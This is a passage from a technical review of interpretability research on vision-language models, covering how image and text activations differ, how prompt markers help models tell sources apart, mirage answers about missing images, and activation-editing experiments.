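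They then show that if the product of the two tangents stays fixed, $\gamma$ is largest when the two angles are equal. But shortening the image vectors raises that product, because the image vectors turn more while the text vectors turn as much as before, so $\gamma$ falls. With updates of length 5 at right angles to the vectors, $\gamma$ is 0.19 when the image and text vectors have lengths 40 and 1, and 0.04 when both have length 1. Under their formula, equal lengths would therefore make similarity decay faster. The assumption that vectors turn randomly is also doubtful in a trained model, since training can teach a layer to turn them in useful directions.

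The formula for turning doesn't depend on any of this, and the proposed correction has to be judged by its results. It adds a normalisation layer after the projector, with starting values set so that image vectors initially match the length of an average text embedding. This requires multiplying by a very small number, which also shrinks the training signal that flows back to the projector and vision encoder. A second version of the method scales that signal back up.

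They trained models on the LLaVA-1.5 design with two language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and a SigLIP vision encoder. The table gives the change in score, in points, relative to the same model without the new layer:

| Benchmark | Llama, new layer | Llama, new layer and rescaled signal | Qwen, new layer | Qwen, new layer and rescaled signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | +0.77 | +0.43 | −1.20 | +0.86 |
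| MM-Star | +3.47 | +3.52 | −2.26 | +0.24 |
| POPE | +0.74 | +0.12 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| SEED-Bench-2 | +4.40 | +2.70 | +2.86 | +1.62 |
| OCRBench | +4.90 | +3.40 | +0.60 | +2.40 |

Llama improved on all five image benchmarks. Qwen got worse on two of them until Li and colleagues rescaled the training signal, and most of its gains were still small after that. All the results come from one random seed, so a gain of 0.24 points could be noise.

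Llama's biggest gain, from 45.19 to 53.21, came on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with no images. The new layer does nothing when the input is only text, so the gain must come from a difference in how training changed the language model's weights. This suggests that very long image vectors disturb training. It is weaker evidence about whether they disturb a trained model processing an image.

Another result is evidence against the idea that image and text positions should turn at the same rate. With the correction in place, image positions at first turned much faster than before, then slowed during training and settled at a new rate. Li and colleagues concede that some difference between the image and text rates may be appropriate.

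### Evidence that image and text converge

Slow turning would tend to keep image vectors near where they started, but it doesn't determine where they end up. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) argued early on that they move towards text. It proposed that a language model's middle layers represent inputs with similar meanings in similar ways, whether the input is English, Chinese, code, sound or an image. The name comes from a neuroscience theory about a brain region that combines information from the different senses.

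In one experiment, LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B processed 1,000 photographs and their captions. At each layer, the average cosine similarity between an image and a mismatched caption was subtracted from the average between an image and its own caption. The difference was positive in both models, although neither model's training explicitly rewards similarity between an image and its caption.

A positive score shows that activations in the two modalities vary together with meaning. It doesn't show that image and text activations occupy the same region. To see why, split an image's activation into a part $m_I$ that all images share and a part $c$ specific to its content. Split the captions in the same way, into a shared part $m_T$ and a specific part, $c'$ for the right caption and $c''$ for a wrong one. Leaving lengths aside, the difference between the two similarities is

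$$(m_I+c)\cdot(m_T+c')-(m_I+c)\cdot(m_T+c'')=c\cdot(c'-c'')+m_I\cdot(c'-c'')$$

The part that all captions share has already dropped out. Averaging over the dataset also removes the last term, because right and wrong captions come from the same pool, which leaves only the match in content. The score would be the same whether $m_I$ and $m_T$ were identical or far apart, so it can't measure the modality gap, the separation between the regions that image and text vectors occupy. Wu and colleagues chose a relative measure because they considered absolute similarities hard to interpret in high-dimensional spaces.

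They also gave LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black images and applied the logit lens to every patch. In some middle layers, the top-scoring word was the name of the colour more than 20 per cent of the time. That is far above chance, because the lens ranks the whole vocabulary. This is another relative test, since it identifies the closest word but doesn't measure how close it is.

### Features that respond to both

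In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) looked for individual features that image and text positions share. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a candidate feature, such as "boots". The researchers trained one autoencoder on each of five layers, from layer 8 to layer 24, of LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5. Each dictionary had about 32,000 features, and an average of five were active at any position.

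Human raters then looked at a random sample of features and separately described the image patches and the text that activated each one. A feature counted as multimodal if the two descriptions matched. The share of multimodal features rose with depth, though Rajaram and colleagues still describe the image and text representations as "quite disjoint". The sample included only a few hundred features and neurons, and whether two descriptions match is partly subjective.

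The sharing also increases in layers where image positions may matter less. When Rajaram and colleagues set all image positions to zero after layer 12, the model's descriptions stayed coherent, though a coherent description can still be wrong about the picture. If later layers use little information from the image positions, features that become shared in those layers may have little effect on the answer.

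Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, sorted activations into clusters instead. Their method models each activation as

$$x=\mu_k+W_k z+\varepsilon$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of cluster $k$, the columns of $W_k$ are ten directions in which members of that cluster vary, $z$ says how far $x$ lies along each of them, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A direction that matters in one part of the space need not matter elsewhere, whereas a sparse autoencoder uses one dictionary for the whole space.

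They fitted 8,192 clusters at each of three layers in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. Image positions far outnumber text positions, so they sampled at most ten of each from every image and caption, and equal numbers of the two. A cluster counted as mixed if neither image nor text made up 80 per cent of its members:

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (layers 8, 16 and 29) | 0 | 55 | 472 |
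| Qwen3-VL (layers 9, 18 and 27) | 464 | 61 | 128 |

LLaVA-1.5 starts with no mixed clusters and gains them with depth, which matches what Rajaram and colleagues found in its successor. Qwen3-VL has the most mixed clusters in its early layers, almost none by the middle layers, and a few near the end. The highest count, 472, is under 6 per cent of the clusters, so the large majority belong to one modality at every layer measured.

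Kachko and colleagues say the early peak in Qwen3-VL is consistent with DeepStack, which adds image features at the first three layers, but they did not test this by training a model without DeepStack. The two models also differ in their training data, vision encoders and position indices. Kachko and colleagues examined only three layers in each model, so they could have missed rises and falls in the counts between those layers. The patterns did hold when they varied the number of clusters, the number of directions and the 80 per cent threshold.

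Clusters that contain both image patches and text don't always group things with the same meaning. One cluster from Qwen3-VL contains patches of polar bears and text about polar bears. Another, from LLaVA-1.5, contains patches that another model labelled as space launches, but only some of its text is about rockets. Other text in the cluster describes a tennis player and a pop artist who each launch something, so the patches and text are related partly by the word "launch".

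### Why the same activations can look close or far apart

Kachko and colleagues also tested whether similar content can be matched across modalities. For each of 1,000 object classes, they used a photograph, the class name as text and a picture of the written name. They averaged the activations for each and checked how often the nearest candidate in another format was the right one, which would happen 0.1 per cent of the time by chance. In several tests at middle layers, the nearest candidate by raw cosine similarity was right only 0.4 to 0.7 per cent of the time. This rose to above 27 per cent when they compared activations by their clusters and their coordinates within those clusters.

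The content did match, but raw cosine similarity failed to detect it. Wu and colleagues, however, found with cosine similarity that images are closer to their own captions. The equation above offers one way to reconcile these results. The term $m_I\cdot(c'-c'')$, which compares what all images share with what is specific to each caption, averages out over many pairs but remains when comparing captions for a single image. Suppose the shared image component raises the score of the caption "dog" by 3 points relative to every other caption, while a correct match in content adds 1 point. Then "dog" scores highest for every image, even though the average image is closer to its own caption than to a random one.

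The result also depends on the layer and the model. At layer 29 of LLaVA-1.5, raw cosine similarity matched photographs with text labels 27.1 per cent of the time, and cluster coordinates raised that only to 34.7 per cent. At layer 27 of Qwen3-VL, switching from cosine similarity to cluster coordinates raised the rate of matching photographs with pictures of written names from 14.9 to 48.6 per cent. LLaVA-1.5 stayed below 5 per cent on that task with either measure. A claim that image and text "align in the middle layers" is therefore incomplete without the model and the measure.

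Experiments that insert text vectors at image positions have had similarly mixed results. Wu and colleagues gave Chameleon images with two colours and replaced the activations for one colour with a vector built from colour words. They report that such edits reliably changed the model's output. Rajaram and colleagues tried to turn one object class into another in LLaVA-NeXT by adding the difference between two text-derived vectors at image positions. This worked no better than adding a random vector, though vectors derived from images did work. Kachko and colleagues moved image activations at layer 8 of LLaVA-1.5 towards the centres of clusters made up mostly of text. This scored 1.244 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combined fluency with the presence of the intended concept, compared with 1.307 for clusters made up mostly of image patches.

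That last result is surprising because LLaVA-1.5 had no mixed clusters at layer 8. Apparently, an image position can hold a vector from the text region and later layers can still use it, even though image activations don't normally fall in that region. A difference in method may explain the disagreement with Rajaram and colleagues. Subtracting one text vector from another removes whatever all text vectors share, so the edited position stays in the image region. Moving an activation towards the centre of a text cluster also adds the shared part. Kachko and colleagues also used a plain grey image, which had no content to interfere with the inserted concept, and they reported the best of 15 strengths for each cluster.

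### Differences that go unused and differences that averages hide

A probe could use vector length to distinguish image positions from text positions, but attention heads can't, because they receive normalised copies of the vectors. In Qwen2.5-VL, image vectors have an average length of 57 at the input and text vectors less than 1, so a classifier using only length would separate them almost perfectly. A linear probe trained on the raw vectors can benefit from this difference without the researcher noticing, which is a reason to normalise activations before probing them. Differences in direction do reach the heads, but have no effect unless the heads' query and key matrices respond to them.

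The opposite mistake is to conclude from a high average similarity that the model can no longer tell image from text. Suppose that, by some late layer, an image vector and a text vector are identical except along one direction $w$. With both scaled to length 1, the image vector has a component of $+0.1$ along $w$ and the text vector $-0.1$. Their cosine similarity is

$$0.99-0.01=0.98$$

A probe that read only $w$ would separate image and text positions without error, even though the two modalities would seem to have merged on a plot of similarity by layer. An attention head could also separate them. If its matrices turned the gap along $w$ into a difference of 5 in attention score, the softmax would give an image position about 148 times the weight of an otherwise identical text position.

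## What happens when image and text labels are removed or swapped

Researchers can remove or swap the labels on an image and a caption in the prompt to test which signals a model uses to tell image from text. If the model still describes the right source, it must be using something other than those labels.

### Asking about one of two conflicting sources

Hua and colleagues gave models an image and a caption that describes a different scene. In one pair, the photograph shows a man playing a saxophone and the caption describes a man walking through a market. They then asked the model about one of the two, with a question such as "What is in the image?" or "What does the caption say?" Because the image and caption conflict, the answer shows which source the model used.

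The photographs and captions come from Flickr30k and MSCOCO, two datasets with several human-written captions per image. To make sure each pair conflicted, the researchers kept a caption only if its similarity to all of the image's own captions was below 0.2, as measured with a sentence-embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors. People who checked 20 pairs in that range found none in which the caption fitted the image.

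Each pair appeared in both orders, and the reported score is the average, so a model can't do well by always describing whichever source comes first. The average hides one difference between the orders, which is that under a causal mask, image positions can use the caption only when the caption comes first. InstructBLIP (2023) always puts the image first, so it was tested only in that order.

An OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether each answer drew on the image, the caption or neither. An answer is valid if it draws on either source. Selectivity is the share of valid answers drawn from the requested source minus the share drawn from the other one:

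$$S=\frac{n_{\text{requested}}-n_{\text{other}}}{n_{\text{requested}}+n_{\text{other}}}$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 90 are valid, with 72 from the requested source and 18 from the other. Selectivity is calculated from the valid answers only, so it is 72/90 − 18/90 = 0.6. It ranges from −1, when all valid answers come from the other source, to 1, when they all come from the requested one.

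A score of zero can mean that the model picks a source at random or that it always picks the same one. To see why, let $p$ be the share of valid answers that describe the image when the question is about the image, and $r$ the share that describe the image when the question is about the caption. Selectivity is $2p-1$ on image questions and $1-2r$ on caption questions. With equal numbers of valid answers to each, the overall score is

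$$S=\frac{(2p-1)+(1-2r)}{2}=p-r$$

Overall selectivity measures how much the question changes the model's choice of source. A model that always describes the image, even when asked about the caption, scores 1 on image questions, −1 on caption questions and 0 overall.

The automated judge agreed with people on 88 of 100 answers. People traced 87 answers to either the image or the text, and the judge chose the same source for 86 of them. People marked the other 13 as "neither", but the judge assigned a source to 11 of these, choosing the image for nine. The judge therefore overstates how many answers are valid and slightly favours the image, but it seldom confuses the two sources. All 100 answers came from normal prompts, so this check doesn't cover prompts with removed or swapped labels.

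### Models with and without markers

Ten of the 11 models had positive selectivity. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B were nearly perfect, while many smaller models often described the wrong source. InstructBLIP-7B scored below zero, and Hua and colleagues suspect the cause is a constant bias created by its fixed order. A constant bias gives a score of zero if the model gives equal numbers of valid answers to both types of question, but a negative score if it gives more to the type it gets wrong. For example, a model that always described the caption and gave 90 valid answers to image questions and 60 to caption questions would have a pooled score of (60 − 90)/150 = −0.2. This explanation is plausible because InstructBLIP-7B gave fewer valid answers than the other models.

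Models that put markers around the image did better than models that don't, but the markers may not be the reason, because the models differ in other ways. Those with markers (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Gemma 3) all date from 2025. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which don't use markers, are two years older and had different training data and weaker language models. The two best models are also larger than the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. Any of these differences could help a model follow an instruction to describe one source and ignore the other.

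LLaVA-OneVision also may not belong in the group without markers, since Lee and colleagues treat the line breaks between its images as markers. A fairer test is to change the markers within a single model.

### Arbitrary labels

Hua and colleagues first tested whether a model can use a label that has nothing to do with images or text. They put "Dax:" before the image and "Wug:" before the caption, then asked about one of the labels. They also used other arbitrary pairs, such as Alpha and Beta. Nothing about the word "Dax" suggests an image, so the model has to connect the label with what follows it in the prompt.

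Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B were nearly perfect at this. InternVL3-14B did worse but still well above chance. All three can therefore use a label purely as a name to retrieve the content that goes with it. But they may not do so in an ordinary prompt, where the question refers to "the image" and only one part of the input is an image.

### Removed and swapped markers

The next experiment used the same three models and put labels in conflict with content. The table shows the prompt formats and the selectivity expected from a model that relies entirely on labels and from one that relies entirely on content, assuming a score of 1 on normal prompts.

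| Prompt | Before the image | Before the caption | Labels only | Inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Image marker | "Caption:" | 1 | 1 |
| Removed | Nothing | Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Swapped | "Caption:" | Image marker | −1 | 1 |

The results fell between the two predictions. Removing the markers lowered selectivity in every model but left it well above zero. Selectivity was still positive with the markers swapped, so the models followed the inputs more often than the labels.

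The overall scores combine very different results for image and caption questions. Selectivity stayed high on image questions whether the markers were normal, missing or swapped, but on caption questions it fell to about zero, and below zero for InternVL3-14B. As a rough illustration, suppose a model without markers always describes the image when asked about the image ($p=1$) and does so half the time when asked about the caption ($r=0.5$). Its overall selectivity is then 0.5, even though it is no better than chance on captions.

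A general preference for the image can't fully explain this pattern. If the model ignored the question, $p$ and $r$ would be equal and overall selectivity would be zero. The unfamiliar format of the altered prompts could also explain it, since these models probably never saw an image marker before ordinary words in training. But if the format had confused the model in general, it should have hurt image questions as well.

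Hua and colleagues attribute the remaining selectivity to differences between image and text vectors, which a linear probe can separate at the input. Other signals may also have remained, such as Qwen2.5-VL's height and width indices or Gemma 3's two-way attention within an image. Deleting a marker doesn't necessarily change either signal, although it could if the software uses the marker to locate the image. The experiment shows that these models can identify an image without markers, but not that they do so using the vectors alone.

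### Why captions depend on their labels

If a prompt has one image, "the image" can refer to only one thing. But the caption is one of several pieces of text, along with the instructions and the question. The model uses the same embedding table for all of them, so nothing about an individual caption word marks it as part of a caption. Without the label, the model has to infer from the content and layout which sentence the question refers to.

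The word "caption" can also refer to writing inside the picture. One photograph shows a building with a slogan on its front. When asked about the caption, Qwen2.5-VL-32B quoted the slogan instead of the sentence supplied as text. In another case, it defined the word "caption". Both answers are reasonable because the request is ambiguous, and neither suggests that the model confused image positions with text positions.

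To test how much the name matters, Hua and colleagues called the same text a "caption", a "text" or a "document", both in its label and in the question. With normal labels, the models did well with all three names. When the labels were missing or swapped, selectivity dropped sharply for "caption" and "document" but barely changed for "text" in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B. InternVL3-14B showed some effect for "text" too.

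This fits the explanation that caption questions fail because of how they refer to the text. A model only needs to distinguish text from image to answer a question about "the text", but for "the document" it has to identify which text counts as a document, and a single short sentence is hard to recognize as one without a label. Hua and colleagues suggest that "document" may also be less distinct from "image" than "text" is, since documents can contain pictures.

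A position's role is the kind of input the model processes it as, which is more specific than its modality. For example, "caption" and "question" are different roles, though both are text. The vectors can show that a position holds text without showing which of these roles it has. Markers can add this information, partly by changing the activations of the content around them. Researchers can measure this effect by editing activations.

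### Markers between several images

When a prompt contains several images, the model also has to keep them apart. Lee and colleagues removed the markers around each image or replaced them with other special tokens, such as the one that opens a chat message:

| Markers around each image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Normal | 59.91% |
| Replaced with other special tokens | 53.92% |
| Removed | 53.46% |

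These scores are for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Mantis, a benchmark of questions about sets of images. The table doesn't identify the model or benchmark, but the paper reports the same score of 59.91 for this pair elsewhere and uses the pair in related experiments. The loss is about 6 percentage points, or 10 per cent of the original score, although the main text describes it as about 10 percentage points.

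The three scores match 130, 117 and 116 correct answers out of 217. If the test has 217 questions, the scores for replacing the markers and removing them differ by only one answer. The loss of 13 or 14 correct answers is larger, but still modest evidence from one small model.

Maps of the model's attention support the result. With normal markers, positions within an image attend strongly to one another, so each image appears as a triangular block. The blocks disappear when the markers are missing or replaced. Replacing a marker still leaves a token between the images, so the model seems to depend on the particular token it learned in training, not just any separator.

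Lee and colleagues also gave each image its own time index. This raised accuracy to 62.21 per cent with normal markers. Without markers, accuracy was 53.92 per cent, so the separate indices didn't make up for the missing markers.

Finally, they strengthened the markers by multiplying their activations by a factor above one. Doing this in the first four layers raised accuracy to 63.13 per cent. Doing the same with substitute tokens gave only 53.00 per cent, and strengthening the real markers in three sets of later layers gave no improvement. They chose the layers and the factor using a tenth of the test set, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new questions.

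Mixing up two images is a different error from mistaking an image for text. In one example, the normal model describes both pictures as showing a man on a bicycle when only the second does. In another, it correctly identifies polar bears and camels but assigns them to the wrong pictures. In both cases, the model extracts visual content but doesn't link it correctly to the image it came from. It could make these mistakes even if it identified every image position as visual.

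### Missing, blank and unrelated images

The experiments above cover only open models, because editing markers requires control over the exact sequence a model receives. The image can be left out with closed models too. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this with Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images that they never supplied. One question is what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind common in benchmark tests, most did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

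Researchers have called a model's answer to a question about a missing image a mirage. The question presupposes an image, and the model continues as if there were one. This shows that the absence of image positions doesn't reliably stop a model from answering. It doesn't show that the model can't tell whether it has received an image, or that it would misidentify image positions if they were there, because a prompt without an image has no image vectors for the model to confuse with text.

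Telling a model that an image is missing can change its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 benchmark questions without their images, sometimes adding that the image was missing and that the model should guess. Accuracy was lower with this addition on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it was lower in 23, higher in five and the same in two. They take this as a sign that the model has two ways of operating, but they do not identify an internal mechanism. The instruction to guess could also lower accuracy by discouraging careful reasoning.

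Blank and unrelated images come closer to testing the use of image positions, because the model still receives image vectors. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) paired each question with its correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field or a wrong image from a different field. A good answer to the black or wrong images would point out the problem or describe what the image shows. Across ten open models, some tested with several random seeds, between 45 and 88 per cent of responses to these images were mirages.

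One of the models, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, uses cross-attention and so has no image positions to mistake for text positions. It still produced mirages at a rate within that range, so mirages must have another cause, at least in this model.

Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to training, which rewards a model for predicting the right answer. The best model that ignores the image does worse than the best model that uses it by

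$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{best}}=I(A;V\mid Q)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, which is lower for better predictions. The right-hand side is the mutual information between the answer $A$ and the image $V$ given the question $Q$, or how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer once the question is known. For a yes-or-no question that the image settles completely, ignoring the image raises the loss by 1 bit if both answers are equally likely from the question alone, but by only about 0.29 bits if "yes" is 95 per cent likely. Training on many predictable questions therefore does little to teach a model to use the image. It also doesn't directly teach the model what to do when the image is absent or wrong, because the training data pair each question with a relevant image.

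After training the models to decline invalid images, Ahmed and colleagues found mirages in 3 to 18 per cent of responses. These occurred mainly when the model was given a wrong image from the same field, and mirages on black images disappeared. The training changed only the projector and small additions to the language model's attention layers, so the vision encoder's output already contained enough information to recognise a black image. The trained models also sometimes declined valid images, at rates between 3.5 and 25 per cent for one model trained with four random seeds.

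A model can also ignore the image even when it is given the right one. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this in the activations of Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. They labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. They then compared pairs of responses, one mirage-like and one not, to different phrasings of the same question about the same image.

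A linear probe on the residual stream of a single response identified the right label 72 per cent of the time for Ovis and 61 per cent for Qwen, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A probe given the difference between the two responses reached 92 and 77 per cent, but this task is easier because the probe only has to distinguish one response from the other. The labels are also uncertain, because a model may use an image properly and still give the answer it would have guessed without one.

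Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that some mirages come from guessing based on the text, while others involve a false internal representation of an image. They have not tested this by changing activations. If the second kind exists, a model could represent visual content at positions that never held an image.

### Images as words and words as images

A description can replace an image and keep much of its content. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, tried this with LLaVA-1.5-7B on 4,500 questions about photographs. They also had an image generator draw a new picture from each description:

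| Input with the question | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 88.29% | 0.088 |
| Written description | 72.30% | 0.254 |
| New image drawn from the description | 84.36% | 0.149 |

Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The image generator worked only from the description, yet its pictures recovered most of the lost accuracy. Kim and colleagues conclude that having a visual signal matters in itself. The generator may also have added likely details that the description left out, such as an object's usual colour. LLaVA-1.5 was also trained to answer this sort of question from images, so a description in place of the image is an unfamiliar format.

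They also found that LLaVA scored 39.77 per cent on general knowledge and science questions that need no image, while the original Vicuna scored 53.87 per cent. Adding a generated picture to each question raised LLaVA's score only to 40.05 per cent. The lack of an image therefore explains very little of the gap, and changes to the language model's weights during visual training are a more likely cause.

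The reverse test presents the same words either as typed text or as a picture of text. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran it on seven models in *Reading, Not Thinking*. The table shows how accurately four of them answered GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In the last column, the model transcribes the picture and then answers from its transcript in a new prompt.

| Model | Typed text | Picture of the text | Transcript, then answer |
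|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.56% | 30.71% | 94.77% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.01% | 42.53% | 87.87% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.30% | 95.30% | 94.47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.83% | 96.51% | 68.16% |

Qwen3-VL-8B can read the problems, since it solves almost all of them from its own transcripts. Sun and colleagues found that picture input made answers 5 to 19 times shorter because models skipped the working. Image questions in training possibly often have short answers, so image input may act as a cue to answer briefly. The models would then be responding to the difference between image and text without being told to. But InternVL3.5-8B and GPT-5.2 did no worse with pictures than with typed text, so the effect isn't universal.

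The appearance of the text also matters. Changing only the font changed accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, and accuracy was lowest with handwriting. On questions about scientific papers, most models did better with images of the original pages than with typed text. A poor score on a picture of text can therefore be due to an unfamiliar font or layout rather than a problem with image input itself.

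*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words in exam questions with pictures. For example, a picture of playing cards might replace the word "cards". All 42 models scored lower, by 4.2 to 47.4 percentage points.

Two control experiments help explain the loss. When the researchers kept the words and added plain white images, accuracy stayed within one point of the typed version, so extra image positions in a sentence do little harm on their own. When they replaced each word with a picture of the written word, the loss was much smaller than with ordinary pictures. The loss therefore came mostly from the difficulty of working out which word a picture stood for, and less from having an image position where the sentence needed a word.

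## What happens when activations are edited

Removing a marker from a prompt prevents later positions from attending to it and changes the activations of the content after it. Researchers can separate these two effects by deleting the marker and then restoring the activations it helped produce.

### Restoring activations after deleting the markers

Hua and colleagues call this experiment freeze-remove. They first run the model on the normal prompt, with markers around the image and "Caption:" before the caption, and record the activations at the image and caption positions. They then delete the markers and run the model again, overwriting the activations at the image and caption positions with the recorded ones. The model computes the activations at the question's positions as usual. Those positions can't attend to the deleted markers, but they can attend to image and caption content that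 the model processed with the markers in place.

Restoring the content recovered only part of the selectivity. It would have recovered none if the markers worked only as tokens for the question to attend to, and all of it if they worked only by changing the content. For caption questions, selectivity rose from near zero to about 0.6 in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, so about 80 per cent of valid answers described the caption, up from about half. The recovery was weaker in InternVL3-14B, where deleting the markers had pushed caption selectivity below zero. Selectivity for image questions rose less, but deleting the markers had hardly reduced it.

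The marker "Caption:" therefore changes how the model represents the words after it, which helps the model find those words later. The caption positions can attend to the marker and pick up part of a role that their input vectors don't give them.

The experiment doesn't show what information the caption positions pick up. It could be the specific role "caption" or something more general, such as the fact that a labelled passage has begun. One test would be to record the activations with "Document:" before the text, restore them in a prompt without markers, and ask about the caption. If selectivity recovered just as much, the restored information would not be specific to captions.

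### Vectors trained to reverse the source

Hua and colleagues also tried to make models describe the wrong source. They added one vector, $\delta_1$, to the image's part of the prompt and another, $\delta_2$, to the caption's part, at a single layer:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i+\delta_1 \;\text{ for the image},\qquad h_j \leftarrow h_j+\delta_2 \;\text{ for the caption}$$

One version added the vectors only at the markers. The other added them only at the content, so every image position received the same $\delta_1$ and every caption position the same $\delta_2$.

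Both vectors started at zero, and gradient descent adjusted them while the model's own weights stayed fixed. When the question was about the image, the training target was the model's normal answer about the caption, and vice versa. In effect, training minimised

$$-\log p_\delta(y_{\text{caption}}\mid q_{\text{image}})-\log p_\delta(y_{\text{image}}\mid q_{\text{caption}})$$

where $q$ is the question, $y$ is the model's normal answer about the named source, and $p_\delta$ is the probability that the edited model gives to that answer. Vectors that made the model always describe the caption would satisfy only half of this objective. The researchers trained on 4,000 image-caption pairs, repeated the procedure at several depths with three random seeds, and tested the results on 100 new pairs.

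In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, applying vectors at the markers brought selectivity close to −1 across a broad range of early and middle layers, so the model almost always described the wrong source. Swapping the markers in the prompt had left selectivity positive. Applying vectors at the content also pushed selectivity below zero, though not as far. In InternVL3-14B, both interventions pushed selectivity far below zero in early and middle layers. In Gemma-3-12B, the vectors worked only in early layers, and those at the content had weaker and less consistent effects.

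Like other steering vectors, these show that a model can be made to confuse its sources, but not how it normally tells them apart, because gradient descent can find any vector that reverses the answer, however it works. To check this, Hua and colleagues trained a single vector at the first position in the prompt and another at the last. The first position comes before both the image and the caption, so a vector there can't directly relabel either of them. Vectors at these two positions still had a substantial effect in InternVL3-14B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, especially in earlier layers. Such a vector may work more like an instruction to answer about the other source.

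Marker vectors had the strongest effect at most layers in all three models, which suggests markers are an especially good place to intervene. The comparison is slightly uneven because each control used one vector at one position, while the marker and content versions used two vectors and usually more positions. The researchers present the experiment as a way to find where edits work best and say they did not isolate a direction that encodes modality.

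The edited answers are also badly garbled. When asked about a photograph of a meal, Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave an ungrammatical version of a caption about road signs. The vectors' training targets were fluent sentences, so the vectors must disturb more than the choice of source. In four of the 12 printed examples, all with vectors at the content, the answer to the image question matched neither source. Selectivity excludes such answers, so a strongly negative score doesn't mean that every answer switched.

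A vector added at some layer can affect the answer only if other positions attend to the edited position in a later layer. In Gemma-3-12B, training found no vector that worked at either the markers or the content from the middle layers onwards. By then, the question's positions have probably received the information needed to choose a source, although adding a single vector may also be too simple an edit to reverse the answer at that depth.

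### The end-of-image token in native models

The models above are all spliced. Serra and colleagues compared two native multimodal models, Chameleon and Emu3, with four models adapted from finished text models: LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U. Like the native models, Janus and VILA-U can generate both images and text. Each released version of Emu3 specialised in either generating or understanding images, so the researchers trained one further to do both.

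Image and text activations stay far apart in the native models. In Chameleon, the median cosine similarity between them was below 0.10 at every hidden layer. It began near 0.2 in both Emu3 and LLaVA-OneVision, then fell to about zero in Emu3 and rose to 0.5 in LLaVA-OneVision. When the researchers clustered the activations, every cluster in Chameleon and Emu3 contained only one modality, while some later-layer clusters in the four adapted models contained both. The separation in Chameleon is compatible with Wu and colleagues' result for that model, because their measure excludes the overall distance between image and text.

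Serra and colleagues next looked for positions that receive a lot of attention from the text and also carry the image's content. They used 10,000 photographs from 100 animal classes. For each activation, they found the 30 nearest activations from other photographs and counted how many came from the same class. At the end-of-image token in Chameleon-7B, more than 40 per cent of these neighbours came from the same class, compared with about 1 per cent by chance.

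Someone going by attention alone would have chosen the last image position instead. In Chameleon-7B's middle and final layers, that position received 66 to 86 per cent of the attention from text to the image, but almost none of its nearest neighbours were from the same class. It behaves partly like a sink token, which receives a lot of attention but carries little content of its own.

To test which positions matter, the researchers blocked text from attending to either the end-of-image token alone or all the image positions before it, by setting that attention to zero in every head. The table gives scores for captions on MS-COCO and for questions on VQAv2, which use different scales. The researchers did not report the effect of blocking all the image positions in Chameleon-34B.

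| Model | Captions, normal | Captions, end token blocked | Captions, image blocked | Questions, normal | Questions, end token blocked | Questions, image blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-34B | 0.47 | 0.01 | — | 0.59 | 0.39 | — |
| Emu3 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
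| Pixtral | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Janus | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| VILA-U | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 |

In Chameleon-7B, blocking the end-of-image token does more damage than blocking all the image positions. Serra and colleagues call this token a narrow gate because most of the image information that reaches the text positions passes through it. In the four adapted models, blocking the token changes little, but blocking the image positions ruins the captions.

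Emu3 fits this description less well. Its caption score roughly halves without the end-of-image token, but its question score falls by only 16 per cent, and blocking the image positions lowers that score more. Short answers to specific questions may depend on details that Emu3 reads directly from the image.

Chameleon-7B seems to have a second route. Blocking only its last image position lowers the caption score to 0.32 and the question score to 0.42, almost as much as blocking every image position. The same edit has little effect in Chameleon-34B.

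With the image positions blocked, Pixtral and VILA-U still score almost 0.4 on VQAv2, presumably because many answers are easy to guess from the question. LLaVA-OneVision and Janus score zero, so besides hiding the picture, the edit may have stopped them from giving usable answers at all.

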